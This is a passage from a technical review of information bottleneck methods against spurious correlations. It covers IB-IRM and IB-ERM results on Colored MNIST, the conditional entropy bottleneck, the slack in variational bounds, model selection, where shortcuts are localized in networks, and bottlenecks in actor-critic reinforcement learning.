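Many datasets are also a single pool of examples with no labels for the environment each one came from. This may not matter much when the signal is fully informative. On CS-CMNIST, IB-ERM and IB-IRM scored within 0.01 points of each other, so the invariance penalty added almost nothing. The missing labels are an obstacle when the signal is only partially informative, because the bottleneck alone selects for the cue. CSIB replaces environment labels with two answers from a person in each round, which takes little effort if the person can make sense of the altered examples.

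### Doubts about the IRM penalty

Critics have found that the IRMv1 penalty can fail for nonlinear models and is difficult to tune. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that these criticisms also apply to IB-IRM because it contains the same penalty. IRM's scores on Colored MNIST illustrate the problem, ranging from 16.5% to 67.0% depending on the setup and the tuning data.

In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) add that no approximation of IRM generally beats well-tuned ERM on accuracy under distribution shift. In their Colored MNIST runs with IRMv1, training and test accuracy added up to about 100%, so one fell as the other rose. A network that switched from the color to the digit would approach 75% on both. These results look more like those of a network that relies less on color without learning much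 about the digit.

The same study also partly supports IB-IRM. Yoshida and Naganuma argue that accuracy alone is a poor test of invariance, so they look at calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They group predictions by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, which gives the expected calibration error. If a model's predictions have the same relation to the label in every environment, this error should not vary between environments.

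For example, a network that follows the color in Colored MNIST with 85% confidence has a gap between confidence and accuracy of 5 percentage points in each training environment and 75 points in the test environment. A network that follows the digit with 75% confidence has no gap in any environment. Yoshida and Naganuma compared several approximations of IRM and found that IB-IRM had the most consistent calibration error across environments, which they take as a sign that compression helps a model become invariant.

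The evidence is suggestive, but a bottleneck can also achieve consistent calibration without being useful. If the two labels are equally common, a network that ignores the picture and gives each label a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated in every environment. A strong enough compression penalty produces that network.

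## Whether the intended signal survives the penalty

A network that ignores its input loses both the spurious cue and the intended signal. Its representation is constant, meaning every input receives the same distribution of codes. It stores zero bits, so it scores zero on the objective $I(Z;Y) - \beta I(X;Z)$. An ideal bottleneck learns something only if another representation scores higher, and whether one does depends on the penalty weight and on how noisy the labels are.

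### The threshold for learning anything

Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, worked out when such a representation exists. They put $\beta$ on the prediction term, so the values below are the reciprocals of theirs. Learning is possible when

$$\beta < \sup_Z \frac{I(Z;Y)}{I(X;Z)}.$$

The right-hand side is the best available rate of exchange, in bits of label information per bit stored. The data processing inequality keeps it at or below 1, and label noise lowers it. For two equally common classes that the input identifies perfectly, with a fraction $\rho$ of the labels flipped at random, their theory guarantees learning whenever

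$$\beta < (1-2\rho)^2.$$

Without flips the limit is 1. With 20% of the labels flipped it is 0.36, and with 40% it is 0.04.

Wu and colleagues trained VIB networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones after flipping 20% of the labels. With $\beta$ above about 0.31, the networks did no better than guessing, even though the digits were legible. Just below that threshold, their accuracy on the true labels rose sharply. In the noisiest settings, the threshold fell to about 0.002, not far above the $\beta$ of 0.001 that worked well for Alemi and colleagues on clean MNIST labels.

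Smaller networks also collapsed under weaker penalties. Wu and colleagues explain that a network cannot distinguish a lack of capacity from a real overlap between the classes. This suggests that intended signals are particularly at risk when they are hard to extract. If a network recognizes an animal's shape unreliably, shape acts like a noisy feature, and a penalty could remove it before an easily detected landscape cue. However, Wu and colleagues varied the size of the network and did not test two competing cues.

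Under the strongest penalty, the information that survives comes from what they call the conspicuous subset, a large group of inputs that strongly predict a label that is rare among the other inputs. On the full MNIST dataset, this subset was mostly images of the digit 1. For Colored MNIST, their theory implies that a faint, noisy code survives up to a $\beta$ of at least 0.56, while an exact copy of the color stops being worthwhile at 0.39. That code arranges images by label probability, so it still follows the color when color and digit disagree.

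### Why deterministic labels make the loss abrupt

If the input fully determines the label, one might expect a stronger penalty to produce a gradually coarser representation. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that it does not. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta I(X;Z) \;\le\; (1-\beta)\,I(Z;Y) \;\le\; (1-\beta)\,H(Y).$$

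The data processing inequality again gives an upper limit, and an exact copy of the label reaches it for every one of these weights. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.99 therefore leaves the ideal solution unchanged, but just above 1 the solution becomes constant. For the cows and camels, this means the shape survives over a wide range of $\beta$, then disappears without weakening first. Nearly deterministic labels behave in almost the same way.

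In practice the safe range can be much narrower. Kolchinsky and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with a noisy bottleneck of two units and found only three outcomes. Without a penalty, the bottleneck held about 11.5 bits. A moderate penalty produced ten compact clusters, one for each digit, which takes about 3.3 bits. A stronger penalty merged everything into a single cluster, at a $\beta$ of about 0.45 instead of 1. They attribute the difference to practical details such as imperfect optimization and errors in estimating mutual information.

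Their remedy is to square the compression term:

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)^2.$$

With the squared penalty, each additional bit increases the penalty by more than the one before. For a deterministic one-bit label, the best code keeps the whole bit up to $\beta = 0.5$ and $1/(2\beta)$ bits beyond that, so it loses information gradually as $\beta$ grows. On MNIST, the squared penalty produced ten clusters at $\beta = 0.05$, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

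A gradual loss of information is easier to control, but it can still remove the distinctions a designer cares about. In one three-cluster solution for MNIST, the ones and the sevens each had their own cluster, and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs at the same weight grouped the digits differently. The digits are about equally common, so merging any eight of them reduces the information in the code by nearly the same amount. The theory also allows a solution with no grouping, in which the code copies the label with some probability and otherwise outputs a fixed symbol.

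### What became of the digit in Colored MNIST

IB-ERM scored 50.2% on Colored MNIST, up from 16.8% for ERM, which suggests that the penalty removed both the color and the digit. This is an inference, because Ahuja and colleagues report no measurement of which features the network kept, but their appendix provides several ways to test it.

The variation in scores is one test of whether the intended signal survives. IB-ERM's scores had a standard deviation of 0.47 points over thirty trials. A classifier that gave all 10,000 test pictures the same label would have a standard deviation of about 0.43 points, because the construction flips a quarter of the labels at random. A network that mixed color and digit could also average 50%, but to vary this little it would have to balance them the same way in nearly every trial. ERM and IRM scores varied more, with standard deviations of 0.82 and 1.65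 points. The IB-ERM average also stayed between 50.2% and 50.5% when Ahuja and colleagues changed the amount of validation data.

The penalty weights tested support the same conclusion. The grid had 25 evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 18,000, so it included nothing between 0.1 and about 750. IB-ERM scored 17.7%, about the same as ERM, when the weight was chosen using data that resembled the training set, but 50.2% when it was chosen using data from the test distribution. The most likely explanation is that the first procedure picked 0.1 and the second picked a weight in the hundreds or thousands.

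The network itself was capable of learning the digit. Trained on pictures whose colors had no relation to the label, it reached 70.4%.

One possible objection is that the same grid of weights produced a gain of 11.5 points over ERM on CS-CMNIST, the ten-class variant. If that gain came from a weight of 750 or more, weights of that size do not always erase the signal. A direct test would be to train one small classifier to predict the digit from the network's internal representation and another to predict the color. If neither did better than guessing, that would confirm that the penalty had erased both.

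Until someone runs that test, the 33-point gain is poor evidence that compression preserved information about the digit. Color indicates the wrong label in 90% of the test pictures, so a network can improve greatly just by ignoring color.

### A penalty that spares label information

The ordinary penalty charges for every stored bit, including those that identify the label. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed to charge only for the remainder. Stored information splits into two parts,

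$$I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z\mid Y),$$

where the last term is what the representation reveals about the input to someone who already knows the label. The conditional entropy bottleneck, or CEB, minimizes

$$I(X;Z\mid Y) - \gamma\, I(Z;Y).$$

Its target is a representation that holds all the label information in the input and nothing else, which Fischer calls the Minimum Necessary Information.

He trains a network this way by replacing the single fixed prior of VIB with a learned distribution of codes for each label. In the earlier example, the code places cows at $+1$ and camels at $-1$ with a noise of 0.1. Its penalty is 3.33 bits when measured against one standard Gaussian, but zero when measured against a separate distribution for each species, provided that each distribution matches the codes of its class. The encoder is then no longer penalized for keeping the two species apart.

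For an encoder without noise, the penalized information is the conditional entropy that Nguyen and colleagues use, so the penalty favors the intended signal only if that signal follows the training label more closely than the cue does. The photographs meet this condition, because the shape adds no penalty while the landscape, which does not always match the species, adds 0.47 bits. Colored MNIST does not meet it, because the digit adds a larger penalty than the color. If the landscape matched the species in every training photograph, it would also add no penalty and would meet Fischer's criterion as well as the shape does.

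CEB also has the same ideal solutions as the ordinary bottleneck. Substituting the split above turns its objective into $I(X;Z) - (1+\gamma)\,I(Z;Y)$, which corresponds to $\beta = 1/(1+\gamma)$. Every positive $\gamma$ gives a $\beta$ below 1, so the ideal objective can't collapse when the labels are deterministic, though it can when they are noisy. Fischer recommends $\gamma = 1$, or $\beta = 0.5$, for deterministic datasets. In Colored MNIST, that setting would leave at most a faint trace of the color. An exact copy of the color becomes worthwhile only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 1.6, and adding the digit only when it exceeds about 8.

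Fischer developed the method for a broader set of problems, including tampered inputs and overconfident predictions, and reports experiments in which it helped. His intuition is that a well-compressed model weights features by their importance for predicting the label, so an attacker has to alter an unimportant feature a lot to change the answer. By the same reasoning, a highly predictive spurious cue receives a large weight.

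### Choosing the penalty weight

Most designers choose $\beta$ by training several models and keeping the one that does best on validation data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three sources of validation data: fresh examples from the training environments, each training environment held out in turn, and the test environment itself. The accuracies below follow from how Colored MNIST is constructed.

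| Validation pictures | Follow the color | Follow the digit | Ignore the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both training environments | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Held-out environment, 80% color agreement | 80% | 75% | 50% |
| Held-out environment, 90% color agreement | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Test environment | 10% | 75% | 50% |

Any validation set taken from the training environments favors the color, and accuracy on it stays at 85% whether or not the model keeps the digit alongside the color. Losing the digit would raise the validation loss by 0.10 bits, but a designer who compares only accuracies would miss this. In general, such data can show that a penalty has removed information needed to predict the training labels, but not that it has removed a signal for which another cue substitutes in the training environments.

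*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes the same problem in trained networks. It reports that saved versions of a model with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test distribution, and gives spurious correlations in the validation set as a major reason.

Selecting models on test images would favor one that uses the digit, but selection can only choose among trained models. In Colored MNIST, no penalty weight makes a digit-only representation optimal for a plain bottleneck, so selection can at best pick the empty representation, which is consistent with the 50.2% score.

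Choosing hyperparameters on the test distribution is also unrealistic. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) rejects it for comparing methods, because methods with more hyperparameters have more freedom to fit the test data. Ahuja and colleagues limited this advantage by trying 25 hyperparameter settings for each of their penalized methods, though ERM had no penalty weight to tune.

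How models are selected can affect accuracy more than the penalty does. On the wildlife camera images, with location L100 held out for testing, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 52.2% accuracy for IRM when they selected models on data from the training locations and 44.2% when they selected them by holding out each training location in turn. ERM scored 50.8% and 47.5%, so IRM did better than ERM under the first procedure and worse under the second. IRM's 8-point drop is larger than the 6.6 points that IB-ERM gained over ERM at the same location in experiments by Ahuja and colleagues.

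*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps validation on training data as the fairest basis for comparison, but questions whether it is the best guide and treats model selection as an open research problem. It also discusses the alternative of selecting models by their accuracy on the worst-performing group. In Colored MNIST, this could mean measuring accuracy only on the 15% of training pictures whose color contradicts the label. A model that follows the color gets all of them wrong, while one that follows the digit gets 75% right. This method uses no test data, but someone must already suspect that color is a spurious cue and record it for each validation picture.

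Theory can at least rule out some penalty weights. Wu and colleagues estimate the learning threshold from the training data by fitting an ordinary classifier, sorting the examples by predicted probability and searching for the conspicuous subset. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with 20% label noise, the estimate and the observed threshold were both about 0.954. A designer can use such an estimate to avoid total collapse, but not to predict which cue will last.

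### The cost in training loss

Even without a misleading cue, a penalty has to earn back the accuracy it gives up. Wang (2025), in *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning*, analyzes this trade-off for robots that learn actions from demonstrations. The expected loss in deployment is the training loss plus the generalization gap, the extra loss on cases outside the training set. If the encoder does not depend on the demonstrations, an upper bound on the gap grows roughly with

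$$\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z\mid Y) + c}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $c$ stands for terms that do not grow with $n$, apart from logarithmic factors. The information term is the one that CEB penalizes. An encoder trained on the demonstrations adds a further term for its dependence on that dataset.

A smaller gap does not guarantee good performance. A robot that always makes the same movement has almost no gap, because it does equally badly everywhere. Wang warns that bottlenecks often raise the training loss but does not measure by how much. In Colored MNIST, the lowest possible training loss is 0.51 bits with both digit shape and color, 0.61 bits with color alone, and 1 bit with neither.

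That increase does not shrink as the dataset grows, whereas quadrupling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound on the gap. Compression should therefore help most when data are scarce, which is when Wang particularly recommends it. However, the bound assumes that the demonstrations come from the deployment distribution, so it offers no guarantee for a robot that relies on a cue that later reverses.

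### Where to put the bottleneck

A bottleneck limits the information available to every later layer, so its position partly determines which signals can survive. Ahuja and colleagues found that, on both of their MNIST tasks, the penalty worked much better when applied to the layer just before the output than to the output itself.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, offer a possible reason. They split image classifiers into six blocks and trained pairs of networks in parallel. The first network in each pair was trained on either clean data or skewed data, in which a cue predicts the label. The second shared the first network's early blocks and trained its remaining blocks on the other kind of data. They then compared errors on clean test images to measure how much each part of the network contributes to the harm done by the cue.

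On Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, training only the last layer on skewed data, with earlier blocks that had learned from clean data, caused at most 0.6% of the full increase in error. For the last layer to do more harm, the earlier blocks first had to encode the background in a usable form. A penalty meant to keep the cue out would therefore have to act before the last layer, although Tsoy and Konstantinov did not test a bottleneck.

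The best position before the last layer seems to vary. For a watermark added to CIFAR-10 images, about 80% of the encoding in one vision transformer occurred in the second and third blocks, while 72% in VGG-11, an older convolutional network, occurred in the fourth. When the cue was a correlation between gender and hair color in portraits, most of the encoding occurred in the fifth block in all four architectures.

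An early bottleneck is also more likely to damage the intended signal, because the network has less chance to separate shape from background before it has to discard something. Knowing where the cue enters is not enough to predict how a regularizer will behave there. The measurements helped predict which changes in learning rate would reduce the harm, but not the effects of changing weight decay, another form of regularization.

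### Keeping the features and choosing later

An opposing approach is to let the network keep its features, including the spurious ones, and decide afterwards which to use. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2023) proposes one version. The approach works only if a network that has learned a shortcut still contains the intended signal.

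Experiments by Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that features learned from skewed data usually retain much of the intended signal. In some of their pairs, the first five blocks learned from skewed data and only the last layer learned from clean data. This removed between 67% and 88% of the additional error in the networks they fine-tuned on strongly skewed data. The last column below combines those percentages with the error rates they report.

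| Network and task | All layers on clean data | All layers on skewed data | Only the last layer on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 2.1% | 18.2% | about 7.4% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 with watermarks | 7.2% | 52.4% | about 18.2% |
| DeiT-Ti, portraits | 5.8% | 20.4% | about 8.0% |

Most of the damage was therefore in how the last layer used the features. The remaining error shows that the earlier blocks had also lost or weakened part of the signal. These figures may make the proposal look somewhat better than it is, because the networks started from features learned on ImageNet, a large general image collection, and the last layer was trained alongside the others instead of afterwards.

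In Colored MNIST, a signal that training does not reward can still be worth keeping. Suppose a representation holds both color and digit, and a designer wants to choose between a classifier that follows color and one that follows the digit. In the test environment, the two classifiers disagree on 70% of the images, and the digit classifier is right on 96% of those. A majority vote over three labeled disagreements would pick the digit classifier more than 99% of the time. If the colors were random, about 25 labeled disagreements would give similar confidence. The designer cannot make this choice if a bottleneck has already discarded the digit.

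Like the combined methods, this approach depends on outside information, because the designer needs examples in which the cue and the intended signal point to different labels. The choice of examples also matters. Retraining the last layer on pictures from the Colored MNIST test environment would teach the model to predict the label from color using the reversed rule, which is right 90% of the time there, and the model would fail again if the original color pattern returned. Randomly colored pictures avoid this because only the digit predicts the label.

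## Whether the penalty measures the information it is meant to remove

VIB minimizes an upper bound on $I(X;Z)$, and IB-ERM minimizes the variance of the network's output, so neither minimizes mutual information itself. Both quantities can fall without the representation losing any information.

### The slack in the variational bound

The VIB penalty exceeds $I(X;Z)$ by $\mathrm{KL}[p(z)\,\|\,r(z)]$, the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. Training can therefore lower the penalty by storing less about the input, but it can also do so without compression, by moving the overall distribution of codes closer to the prior.

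The one-coordinate code for cows and camels shows how large the difference can be. The prior is again a standard Gaussian.

| Cow mean | Camel mean | Noise $\sigma$ | Penalty, bits | $I(X;Z)$, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.1 | 14.87 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.2 | 4.51 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.91 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

In the first three rows, a threshold halfway between the means identifies the species practically without error, so the code carries one full bit in all three. Moving from the first row to the third lowers the penalty by 11.54 bits but removes no information. Raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the penalty by another 2.15 bits but removes only 0.09 bits of information. The last step is the only one where most of the drop in the penalty reflects lost information, with the penalty falling by 0.46 bits and the information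 by 0.43 bits.

Alemi and colleagues plot the upper bound for their MNIST networks, but in the text they call it the mutual information. The difference matters at the values they report for the best settings, which run from 10 to 100 bits. A code can hold at most $\log_2 60{,}000 \approx 15.9$ bits about which of the 60,000 training images it came from. If the penalty on those images is 100 bits, it exceeds the mutual information by at least 84 bits.

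The bound is more useful when it is small, because the true information can never exceed it. The error rate of these networks rose sharply once $\beta$ passed about 0.01, where the bound fell below the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. The true information must therefore also have been too low to identify the digit.

A better prior reduces the slack. According to *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021), the bound is tight if the true distribution of codes belongs to the prior's family. A Gaussian prior with a learned mean and variance would immediately lower the first row of the table to 3.33 bits, but no lower, because two narrow clusters do not form a single Gaussian.

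Fischer's CEB reduces the slack further by learning a distribution for each label. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues argue in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) that training these distributions together with the encoder keeps the slack small. If the distributions are Gaussian, the slack disappears only if the codes within each class are also Gaussian. Many implementations still use a fixed prior, including the reinforcement learning method in *Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration* (2021).

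### Infinite information in networks without noise

Most networks have no noisy encoder, and for them mutual information can be meaningless. Suppose a network reads a brightness $x$, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and outputs $z = x/1000$. Multiplying $z$ by 1,000 recovers every decimal place of $x$. Each decimal place carries 3.32 bits, and there are infinitely many, so $I(X;Z)$ is infinite. By this measure, a network that scales the landscape's signal down to a millionth of its original size has discarded no information about the landscape.

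Digital images take finitely many values, so the information is finite, but this hardly makes it more useful. If a network gives each of $N$ sample images a different code, the estimate from that sample saturates at $\log_2 N$ bits, whatever the network has learned. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) demonstrates this saturation on synthetic data. It then studies networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, where the information in a layer equals the entropy of its outputs. By the paper's criterion, 10,000 images give a reliable estimate only for layers of up to about ten neurons.

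A common workaround is to sort the activations into bins and compute the entropy of the bins. Halving every activation makes the values occupy fewer bins and lowers the estimate, even though doubling them would recover the originals. The estimate therefore depends more on the geometry of the representation than on the information it contains.

Noise gives shrinkage a real effect. If a Gaussian signal has standard deviation $s$ and the network adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noisy value carries

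$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\big(1+s^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

bits about the signal. That is 3.33 bits when the signal is ten times as large as the noise and 0.5 bits when they are equal. Shrinking the signal now destroys information because the noise stays the same size.

The effect of scaling a feature down also depends on the kind of noise. Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation by a random factor centered on 1. Adilova and colleagues prove that this too makes $I(X;Z)$ finite for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, provided the input distribution is bounded. But multiplicative noise shrinks along with the signal, so scaling a feature down still removes no information.

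### Variance as a stand-in for entropy

IB-ERM penalizes variance because variance gives an upper bound on entropy. For continuous outputs, Ahuja and colleagues use the differential entropy $h(Z) = -\int p(z)\log_2 p(z)\,dz$, which has no lower limit unless the output contains some noise.

To derive the bound, let $g$ be the Gaussian density with the same mean and variance $v$ as $Z$. The logarithm of $g$ is quadratic in $z$, so its average depends only on the mean and the variance, and comes out as $-\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e v)$. Since a KL divergence is never negative,

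$$0 \le \mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,g] = -h(Z) + \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e v),$$

and therefore $h(Z) \le \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e v)$. Lowering the variance lowers this ceiling. Dividing the output by 10 divides the variance by 100 and reduces both the ceiling and the differential entropy by 3.32 bits, even though multiplying by 10 would restore every value.

Suppose the output is $+a$ for cows and $-a$ for camels. The last column below adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

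| $a$ | Variance before noise | Information without noise, bits | Information with noise, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.007 |

Without noise, the variance can fall by a factor of 10,000 without any loss of information. When noise is added, reducing the variance does lose information, but little is lost until the signal is close to the noise in size. The first twenty-five-fold reduction removes only 0.09 bits. The penalty changes with $a$ in the same way in both cases, because independent noise adds the same constant to the variance for every $a$. The noise limits information only if the later layers can use only the noisy value.

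This matters most when the penalty applies to a hidden layer. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In such a network, dividing a hidden layer's activations by 100 and multiplying the next layer's incoming weights by 100 reduces the hidden variance by a factor of 10,000 without changing any predictions. Weight decay would discourage this rescaling by penalizing large weights, and the theorem about IB-ERM rules it out by requiring a minimum weight size.

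At the output layer, the penalty directly limits the classifier's confidence, because no later layer can undo the shrinkage. A classifier that is always right has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.01 bits if its outputs are $\pm5$ and 0.45 bits if they are $\pm1$, so shrinking the outputs to reduce the penalty raises the prediction loss.

Limiting a classifier's confidence can have bottleneck-like effects without any estimate of mutual information. Label smoothing does this by training on softened targets, such as 95% "cow" instead of 100%. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, proves that label smoothing can reach optimal bottleneck solutions if the model is flexible enough and no input appears with two different labels. In Kudo's experiments, label smoothing also made networks less sensitive to nuisances and to features that add nothing once another feature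 is known, such as the landscape when the animal's shape already identifies it.

Variance and entropy can also rank two features in opposite orders. In Deng and Jia's counterexample, the intended feature takes six values and has higher entropy than the cue. It also has higher variance, at 9.67 compared with 1 for the cue in one of the environments. Measuring the intended feature in units ten times as large lowers its variance to 0.097 but leaves its entropy at 2.58 bits. With weights of a fixed size, the variance penalty then favors the intended feature, while the entropy penalty still favors the cue. IB-ERM's benchmark gains are therefore evidence about a variance penalty, and how far they carry over to an entropy penalty depends on the scale of the features.

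### Compression and performance on new samples

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), proposed that compression happens without any penalty. They reported that small networks first fit the labels and then lose information about the input over a longer phase, which they attributed to the randomness of SGD. The proposal attracted attention as an explanation for why networks generalize to new samples.

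Saxe, Bansal and colleagues replied in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018) that the two phases, their link to generalization and their origin in SGD do not hold in general. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that experiments from 2018 found no compression phase in ReLU networks. In a 2019 update of their paper, Saxe and colleagues found that networks can compress task-irrelevant information while their total information about the input keeps rising. The total can therefore be a poor guide to whether a network has removed a particular cue.

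Nothnagel and Geiger's binary networks avoid the most serious estimation problems. They trained 375 of them on four datasets, varying the architecture and the weight decay. Most networks lost at least a quarter of their peak information by the end of training, but this compression was not consistently linked to accuracy on held-out samples. On MNIST, the rank correlation between information and accuracy was −0.76 for one architecture and +0.78 for another. A negative value means that the more compressed networks did better. On CIFAR-10, two variants of the same convolutional network gave −0.64 and +0.49. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that a representation can become compressed by losing irrelevant details or by losing information the task needs.

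Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a generalization bound in 2023 that *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first rigorous one based on the bottleneck. Earlier arguments treated the encoder as fixed in advance. A learned encoder, however, could be a lookup table that outputs the correct label for each of 10,000 training photographs and a random label for any other. Its representation holds only one bit about each training photograph, so it looks perfectly compressed, but the table stores up to 10,000 bits. The 2023 bound accounts for the table by including a term for how much the encoder depends on the training set. It applies to new samples from the training distribution.

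Yang and colleagues show that the number of bits needed to write down the network's weights is an upper limit on this extra term. That connects the bottleneck to the description length that Marty and colleagues use to explain simplicity bias. They also propose a measure that avoids estimating mutual information:

1. Divide the training data into blocks.
2. Train on the first blocks, and count the bits needed to encode the next block's labels using the network's predictions.
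3. Repeat until every block has been used, and add up the bits.
4. Subtract the bits that the final network needs for the same labels.

The result, called the prequential regret, is small when the network learns a reliable rule early. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret limits the description length of the weights and yields a generalization bound, but the proof assumes a condition that they cannot check directly for deep networks. The bound applies when the training and test examples come from a random split of one dataset.

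Yang and colleagues compared the regret with the gap between training and test loss in 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The linear correlation was 0.92, against 0.21 for the estimated $I(X;Z)$ averaged over layers. The rank correlations were much closer, at 0.88 and 0.85, so estimated compression ranked these networks quite well by how much they overfitted, though the relation was far from linear. They took the mutual information figures from Kawaguchi and colleagues, who had used the same grid of settings.

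Adilova and colleagues tested another common assumption, that networks with less information about the input form tighter clusters for each class. They trained about 500 models on five image and text datasets, some with CEB and some with Gaussian dropout. To measure clustering, they divided the variance within classes by the squared distance between class centers, so lower values mean tighter clusters. The rank correlation between this measure and mutual information was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data for the CEB models, and −0.46 on training data for the dropout models. Networks with tighter clusters tended to hold more information about the input, although the correlation was positive under some training settings.

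The formula for noisy signals shows that a tight cluster can carry more information about individual inputs than a loose one. If the codes in a class have a spread of 0.1 and the noise is 0.001, each coordinate carries 6.64 bits about which member of the class the input was. If the spread and the noise are both 1, it carries only 0.5 bits. A plot of ten neat clusters therefore cannot show that a network has discarded information about the background. The CEB models with more information were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.74, but this was measured on ordinary test sets, not shifted data.

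*Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) gives a broader set of generalization bounds that involve information loss, the largest possible loss, and the uncertainty about the label that remains once the features are known. The probabilistic bounds again assume independent samples from one distribution.

Such guarantees can hold for a classifier that relies on a spurious cue. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only color needs one bit of representation and a very short rule. It is as accurate on new pictures from the training environments as on the training data, so its expected generalization gap is zero, but it fails when the relationship between color and label reverses.

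### Bounding the information that remains

A low enough upper bound can still prove that a network has lost information. Subtracting $I(Z;Y)$ from the VIB penalty gives an upper bound on $I(X;Z\mid Y)$, the information the code holds about the photograph beyond the species. A designer can replace $I(Z;Y)$ with $H(Y)$ minus the cross-entropy loss, which can be computed from an ordinary training run. The result is still an upper bound, because this estimate never exceeds the true $I(Z;Y)$.

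For the code with means of $\pm1$ and noise of 0.5, the penalty is 1.18 bits and the label information is 0.91 bits, which leaves at most 0.27 bits for everything else. The landscape has 0.469 bits of entropy given the species, so the code cannot have stored it completely. If the code tracked the landscape instead of the species, the penalty would still be 1.18 bits, but the label information would be at most 0.531 bits. That would leave at least 0.65 bits, enough to store the landscape. For Alemi and colleagues' digit classifier, even a penalty of 10 bits would leave at least 6.7 bits, enough for several binary cues.

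If a probe, like the small classifiers suggested earlier for Colored MNIST, can predict the cue from the code, the code contains some information about the cue. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple to extract it. The probe also needs test examples in which the cue and the label are unrelated. Otherwise, it could predict the landscape from a code that stores only the animal's shape.

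The penalty limits the code's information only on average over the training inputs, so an unfamiliar landscape could still change the code substantially. Tests on shifted data can detect the resulting errors. However, higher accuracy on those tests shows only that the predictions depend less on the cue or, as probably happened with IB-ERM on Colored MNIST, less on the image as a whole. The representation may still contain the cue, so training a new final layer on it could bring the shortcut back.

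## Bottlenecks in reinforcement learning and what their tests can show

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, chooses an action and sometimes receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$, so that the agent collects more reward. Spurious cues can mislead an agent much as they can a classifier. For example, if the rewarded object is always in the same place, the agent may learn to go to that place and ignore the object. Several groups have built bottlenecks into agents, mostly hoping to improve performance in unfamiliar game levels or with altered robot bodies.

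### Why agents differ from classifiers

Unlike a classifier, whose training set is fixed, an agent generates its own data through its actions. If it falls into the first pit of a level, it gets no data from the rest of the level. A noisy encoder is therefore riskier for an agent than for a classifier, because a bad draw of the code can cause a bad action and end the episode early.

Igl and colleagues identify two further problems with noise that come from how actor-critic methods learn. In these methods, one part of the network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from a state. The advantage is how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, so noise in the critic's estimates adds noise to every update of the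 actor.

The other problem arises because the method Igl and colleagues use, proximal policy optimization (PPO), reuses data collected by a slightly older policy. PPO corrects for the difference by weighting each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Suppose the old policy jumped with probability 0.5. If a different draw of noise changes this to 0.25, the ratio is 0.5 even though the agent has learned nothing in between.

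Early training data are also narrow, because the agent mostly sees states close to where it starts. It can therefore mistake a coincidence among those few states for a rule. Igl and colleagues see this as the main reason to try a bottleneck, since VIB helped most in their supervised test when examples were scarce.

### A bottleneck for an actor-critic agent

Their method, Information Bottleneck Actor Critic (IBAC), places a VIB encoder between the state and the rest of the network. The part of the loss that trains the actor is

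$$-\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\,\log q(a\mid z)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z\mid s)\,\|\,r(z)\big],$$

where $A(s,a)$ is the advantage. This is the VIB loss with the action in place of the label, weighted by how well the action turned out. The full loss also includes the critic's prediction error and a bonus for keeping the choice of action random enough to explore. The critic reads the same code $z$ as the actor.

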